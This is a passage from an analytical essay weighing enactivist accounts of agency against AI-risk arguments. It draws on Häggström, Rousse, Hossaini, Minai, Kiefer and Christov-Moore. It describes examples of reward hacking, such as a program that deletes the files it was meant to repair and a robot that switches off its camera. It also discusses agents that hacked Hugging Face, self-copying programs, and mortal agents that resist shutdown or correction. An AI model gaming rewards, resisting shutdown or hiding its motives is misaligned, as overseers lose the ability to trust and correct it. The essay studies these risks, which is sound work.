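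Another of their examples works less well. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who looks for ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to a general who must keep working out what the problem is. The general may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war, but winning the war is still her goal, so she rethinks only the means. They needed an example in which she also asks whether the war is worth fighting.

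The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the risk argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligent Go program could consider any thought that a person can, but he distinguishes considering a thought from accepting it. An intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and it will conclude that it isn't. If the Go program values only winning at Go, it will judge killing everyone to be bad only if that means fewer wins. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* made the same point, that agents can consider propositions without being moved by them.

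Häggström also describes how a machine would reflect on its goal. Suppose a paperclip-making machine considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs a criterion for choosing between the goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It would switch if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it changed its goal, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. In both cases it has reflected on its final goal using only instrumental intelligence.

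This is a good answer to anyone who expects intelligence alone to correct a machine's goals. Häggström allows one exception, an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to follow. He doubts that one exists but doesn't rule it out. There are also possibilities in between, in which reflection leads to one of several stable goals. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent. Each might stay loyal to their own country, because that loyalty came from their history rather than from reasoning.

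But the answer depends on the machine already having a fixed final goal, and Häggström admits that this makes part of his reasoning circular. Another commenter cited AIXI-tl to argue that such a machine is possible. AIXI-tl is a mathematically defined agent that would be superintelligent but needs too much computation to build. Someone objected that AIXI cannot reason about its goals, so we can't infer from it what would happen to a system that can.

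People can reason about their goals and sometimes change them as a result. Häggström suggests that this flexibility may come from confusion about what we want, and says it is open to debate whether people have final goals at all. If they have none, general competence can't require one, since people are generally competent. Soares's claim would still hold, because people clearly do steer towards outcomes. But risk theorists would need another reason to expect a generally competent machine to pursue one fixed goal.

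The paperclip maker also creates a problem for anyone who wants to accept both traditions in full. It understands people well enough to outwit them and copes with situations nobody foresaw, but its only goal is one that somebody assigned. The enactivists hold that general competence requires a concern of one's own, so either they are wrong or such a machine is impossible.

Evidence that made the paperclip maker more believable would therefore count against the enactivist claim. Suppose a machine with an assigned goal turned out to be very good at judging what mattered in unfamiliar situations, and that this result was three times as likely if the enactivists were wrong as if they were right. The result would exactly cancel their argument in the example above, and the probability of the enactivist claim would fall from 69 to 43 per cent. The probability of the risk theorists' claim would also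 fall, from 92 to 86 per cent, because it would lose the support of the enactivist argument.

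## What does each view imply about the danger from AI?

The need to plan for a machine like the paperclip maker depends partly on the entailment claim. An enactivist who thinks that nothing could be so competent without a concern of its own, and that no program will ever have one, need not plan for such a machine. Risk theorists want to know how to prevent it before developers build one. Other writers share the enactivists' view of what agency is but draw different conclusions. Some fear machines that come to resemble organisms, while others think a closer resemblance would make machines safer.

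### Harm from ordinary tools

Jaeger uses his case against machine agency to argue that people should worry about the AI they already have. This conclusion also depends on the premise that only an agent in the biological sense could escape human control and threaten humanity.

B. Scot Rousse, a philosopher who studied under Dreyfus, describes one harm that tools could do without being agents. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) starts from Russell's warning that people who hand over more and more work to machines will forget how to run their own civilisation. Rousse thinks they could also lose the ability to care, which he treats as a set of skills: noticing what matters, finding words for it, committing oneself without guarantees, and coordinating with other people through requests and promises. People keep these skills only by using them. Finding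 the phrase "sexual harassment", for example, helped women see a common mistreatment at work more clearly and organise against it. Rousse fears that people who let AI draft their arguments will skip the effort that produces such phrases. In an August 2026 post of the same title, he says that by "existential" he means the extinction of meaning in human life, not of the human species.

Rousse's short position paper does not measure whether anyone is losing these skills. But if he is right, the harm grows as the tools improve, because an assistant that always books the right hotel leaves its user less to work out for herself. So someone who agrees with Jaeger about machine agency still has reason to worry about more capable machines.

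Even if Jaeger is probably right, it would also be rash to ignore the larger risk. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure that he is right, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if he is wrong. The chance of catastrophe is then one in 200, a risk few people would accept when boarding an aeroplane. This calculation also assumes that there is no risk if Jaeger is right, which writers on AI risk deny.

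### Danger without concern

*AGI doesn't need understanding, intention, or consciousness in order to kill us*, a forum post from the early days of ChatGPT, states their reply in its title. It defines intelligence as the ability to compress information about the past to predict the future and act towards an objective. A system can meet this definition even if nothing matters to it. In one of the post's examples, a program for repairing faulty software learned to produce an empty output and delete the target files, so that it had nothing left to repair. The program had no concerns of its own, but it still destroyed files that somebody wanted.

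Natural selection, a more serious example, has no plans and cares about nothing, yet it produces viruses that kill millions of people. Another example is a hypothetical computer, far larger than anyone could build, that simulates every possible robot and keeps the design whose effects come closest to some target. That design would be extremely good at reaching the target, and at getting people to build it if that helped. The danger in this case comes from how well the search works, regardless of whether the computer cares about the result.

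Enactivists have a good reply to the example of the imaginary computer, which is that no real system can try everything. A real system must ignore nearly all designs and consequences without considering them, which Dennett's third robot could not do. If only a being with its own concern can do this well, then a search without concern would be far too slow in practice to pose the danger it does in theory.

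How reassuring this is depends on how much a machine can do with a sense of relevance borrowed from people. A machine also doesn't need general competence to do damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had misunderstood how their own tests were scored. Jaeger grants that algorithms can outperform people at well-defined tasks, and breaking into a particular computer is a fairly well-defined task. So even if he is right that no algorithm is an agent, people may still be unable to control some algorithms.

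### Agency without intelligence

Ali Hossaini of King's College London agrees that free agency has so far appeared only in living things, but he draws a more worrying conclusion. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, he points out that evolution produced agents long before it produced intelligent ones. He defines an agent as something that makes its own components, reproduces, and captures energy to do work. Bacteria meet this definition, but viruses don't, since they are inert outside a cell. He writes that "dumb bacteria kill more people than smart bombs", so he thinks people who watch only for superintelligence are watching for the wrong threat.

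Hossaini supports this with cases in which simple systems do surprisingly difficult things. Bees can solve counting tasks without any concept of number, because they fly past a target in a pattern that simplifies what they see. In 1998, researchers put a small neural network into a crude robot, and the robot learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Hossaini argues that if such a robot could also produce its own replacements, it might spread like zebra mussels, an invasive species that does great harm without any intelligence. He wants engineering standards that stop machines from seeking energy directly from their surroundings, audits of energy use to detect self-sustaining programs on the internet, and plans to contain them modelled on epidemic control.

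A ban on gathering energy would prohibit some harmless machines, such as a solar-powered Mars rover, but would not cover a program that pays for its electricity by renting servers with stolen money. Audits would also have trouble finding small intruders, because a program that uses one kilowatt in a 100-megawatt data centre accounts for 0.001% of the electricity, far less than the ordinary variation in demand.

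Robots that build their own replacements also seem a long way off, because they would need to make motors and computer chips. Self-copying software is more plausible. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* gives a reason to doubt that a drive to survive will appear by accident in today's models. Training rewards a model for predicting text or following instructions, not for persisting.

That reply works for models that developers train, but programs that copy themselves need no trainer. Suppose each copy of a program is replaced every day by two copies, and each copy of a slightly altered version by three. If the two versions start in equal numbers, the altered one will outnumber the original by about 58 to 1 after ten days, although nobody chose it. Hossaini says that computer viruses, as far as anyone knows, do not mutate spontaneously. His warning would be much more urgent if programs that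 could rewrite themselves began to spread without human help.

### Why Minai expects general intelligence to be risky

Of the writers discussed so far, Minai comes closest to holding both the enactivist and the risk argument. He considers general intelligence inherently risky. He sorts what people want from AI into two groups. Obedience, honesty and transparency are among the attributes that would make a machine safe. Autonomy, self-motivation, creativity and lifelong learning are among those that would make it useful. He then argues as follows:

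1. A machine that can serve people across the whole range of their needs must have the useful attributes.
2. A machine with those attributes is able to deceive, disobey and do harm.
3. Because it keeps learning, whatever good behaviour it starts with may wear off.
4. So no machine can be both fully useful and perfectly safe.

The second step shows only that a machine would be able to do harm. A surgeon is able to kill her patients, but they don't conclude that she is likely to. The third step has to show that the machine would be inclined to do harm, but it shows only that a machine may change for the worse. An obedient machine might instead learn to understand its instructions better. Minai's strongest reason for expecting trouble is his claim that the machine would need drives of its own, which might conflict with what people want. If a robot waiter can do its job with only the restaurant's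 goals, as the earlier discussion suggested, there doesn't have to be a conflict.

Minai concludes that people should settle for what he calls bounded alignment, in which a machine's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. This is roughly what people expect of one another and of trained animals. But he expects millions or billions of these machines to operate in the physical world and online. If a billion of them each made 100 decisions a day, and only one decision in a million was unacceptable, they would still make 100,000 unacceptable decisions a day. Society copes with people's bad behaviour partly because no single person is much cleverer than everyone else. Minai admits that if machines become significantly more intelligent than humans, people may have no more influence over their attitudes than chimpanzees have over ours.

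Minai advises making artificial agents more like animals and teaching them values in stages, as people teach children. He compares the present method, training a model on huge amounts of data and then correcting its behaviour, to civilising an adult raised by wolves. Early moral training might well produce more reliable values. The advice to copy animals is harder to reconcile with the rest of the paper. A machine with familiar motives would be easier to understand, but some familiar motives are dangerous, and Minai himself lists dominance-seeking among the drives that grow out of self-preservation.

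### Indifference and deep alignment

In *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* (2026), a post about a public conversation he took part in that July, Rousse blames the paperclip maker's behaviour on a lack of care. The machine can work out how to make paperclips, but it can't ask why they matter or which goals are worth pursuing. He thinks today's AI systems are similarly indifferent to what they do and whether it is worth doing. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025), where he works, present an earlier version of this reading alongside Max Weber's "iron cage" and Heidegger's complaint that modern technology leads people to treat the planet and each other as resources. In that context, the paperclip maker also illustrates what people might become.

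Häggström would say that the machine can consider whether paperclips are worth making, but that it will judge this by how many paperclips result. He and Rousse expect the same behaviour from it, but their diagnoses suggest different remedies. If the machine has the wrong goal, as Häggström thinks, its makers should find a way to give it a better one, whereas if the problem is that it doesn't care about anything, as Rousse thinks, perhaps they should build a machine that can.

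Kiefer gives a more general argument for trying. By "deep alignment" he means agreement in the structure of motivation itself, close enough to give people confidence that a machine values anything at all. He thinks that digital systems lack real motivation and that this explains reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in a way its designers never intended. For example, a cleaning robot that loses points whenever it sees a mess might switch off its camera. People do something similar when they take drugs for pleasure, but they can have grounds for stopping. Kiefer argues that a system built only to maximise reward has no such grounds, and that understanding the world better would only help it find more ways to cheat.

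Kiefer argues that people can sensibly try to instil values only in something able to value. He admits that a machine with real motives might be self-interested, but he thinks people could at least address that problem with tools they already use on each other, such as education and culture. He also expects such a machine to be harder to scale up. Developers can copy a digital model's knowledge cheaply and exactly, but the thinking in Kiefer's machine is inseparable from one particular piece of hardware and is lost when that hardware fails.

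If that is right, a caring machine would at least spread slowly. But people also want safety from machines that value nothing, and deep alignment may be unnecessary for that. A town that commissions a footbridge needs the machine to build it without hurting anyone, whatever is going on inside the machine. Kiefer himself describes how a system without real motives could become dangerous. A program whose only objective is to predict its next input might, in theory, take control of resources to make its inputs easier to predict.

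He has another reason for wanting machines that can value things. If AI ever replaced humanity, he says, even people who welcome machines as the next stage of evolution should regard it as a disaster for life unless those machines could feel and value. This reason concerns what kind of successor would be worth having, and it doesn't imply that a machine with feelings would let people live.

### Mortality as a safety measure

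Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, propose a way to build concern into machines. Kiefer and Rousse are among the co-authors. In most reinforcement learning, a program that "dies" in a game simply starts again. Christov-Moore and colleagues want to train agents whose sensors, motors and decision-making can all suffer damage, and which can reach states from which they never recover. They expect care for others to develop from this in several steps:

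1. A mortal agent must keep acting to stay in working order.
2. Over a long period, the best way to do so is to keep many options open.
3. Other agents can widen or narrow those options.
4. So the agent learns how others work and protects those it depends on.
5. It may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

Up to the fourth step, the agent's care is a means to its own survival. Similarly, a dairy farmer looks after his cows because he depends on them, and he sends them to slaughter when they stop giving milk. The fifth step is supposed to turn dependence into something more like friendship, so the proposal's value as a safety measure depends mainly on that step.

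Christov-Moore and colleagues cite two experiments in its support. In the first, a simulated agent tried to keep its future as varied as possible. When its picture of the world included a pet, it gave up some of its freedom so the pet could move around more, although nobody had told it to help. The result is striking, but a frightened pet running in circles may add as much variety to the agent's future as a contented one.

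The second experiment is closer to the question of care. Pairs of agents had to keep their internal conditions in balance in order to survive. Agents that could merely observe a partner's condition did not help. They helped only when the partner's troubles formed part of their own drive. To see why, suppose an agent tries to minimise

*D* = *a*² + *wb*²

where *a* is its own shortage of food, *b* is its partner's, and *w* is the weight that the partner's shortage has in the agent's drive. The agent is short by 2 units, its partner is short by 5, and there is one unit of food to be had. Eating it lowers *D* by 3, because *a*² falls from 4 to 1. Giving it away lowers *D* by 9*w*, because *b*² falls from 25 to 16. The agent will therefore share only if *w* is more than a third. If *w* is zero, it will eat the food while its partner starves, however well it understands what is happening.

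In an arrangement like this, mortality gives the agent a reason to look after itself, and its regard for anyone else comes from *w*. A designer who has to set *w* is still specifying what the machine should value, which is the task that mortality was meant to make easier. Evolution or learning might set *w* high in agents that need each other, but powerful machines may not need people for long. Minai expects them to face different hazards from humans and to copy their minds easily, so they and humans would share little of the predicament on which the proposal depends.

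Christov-Moore and colleagues also hope that mortal agents will be cautious, since an agent that knows some losses are permanent will avoid drastic gambles. But they define a permanent loss from the agent's own point of view, and the clearest example is being switched off for good, so the caution that discourages the agent from wrecking the world also gives it a reason to prevent its own shutdown. They acknowledge that such agents might resist shutdown or correction, but suggest that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous. They don't compare the two risks in detail. Shutdown would also raise a moral problem, because if the agent really had something to lose, people would have a reason not to switch it off when they most needed to.

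### Would a caring machine care about people?

On the day of Rousse's July conversation, his friend Blake Elias challenged him on whether anyone should want machines that care, an objection Rousse quotes in his post. Elias had assumed that people should obviously build such machines, until he noticed that they "might not care about the same things we care about". Once the machines stopped acting as if they cared about the tasks people set them, people might find that the machines didn't care about the tasks or about people.

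Elias calls this a paradox, but it is closer to a trade-off. The more fully an assistant's goals are its own, the less reason its owner has to expect them to match hers. The hotel assistant screens listings because its owner asked it to, and it has no competing interests. An assistant with concerns of its own might find it tedious to check wheelchair access and bathroom doors, and prefer to do something else.

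Rousse found the objection forceful and promised a longer answer. The paper he presented at a conference about two weeks later is about human care, but in it he concedes the point Elias relies on. He calls care morally neutral, since members of a drug cartel care about their operation just as much as the staff of Médecins Sans Frontières care about theirs. To care responsibly, he says, people must also respect constraints such as accountability, reciprocity and not dominating others.

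If the same is true of machines, those constraints would provide most of the protection for people, and a machine may not need to care in order to observe them. An indifferent machine that stops when someone tells it to is already accountable in one useful way. Care might still help, as it does for Spivak's nurse, who looks at the patient when the heartbeat reading is useless. But a machine would offer this benefit only if it too cared about the patient, since one that cared deeply about paperclips would be just as resourceful when its paperclip counter broke.

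Current models start out closer to people than an arbitrary alien mind would, because they learn early on from human writing what people mean by words like "honesty" and "helpfulness". *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes this point, but also grants that a system can know what these words mean without being motivated to be honest or helpful.

People who favour caring machines sometimes compare training AI to raising a child. Rousse draws on the writer Brian Christian, who makes this comparison, and on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who holds that good caregivers support a child's growing independence rather than aim at a fixed result. Parents accept that their children may come to care about quite different things. They can do so safely because a child grows up slowly among people who are at least as strong and who will notice if something goes badly wrong. A machine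 that learned faster than its makers and could hide its motives would give them much less time to notice. Before building a machine that cares, the makers would need a reliable way to find out what it cares about while they could still correct it.
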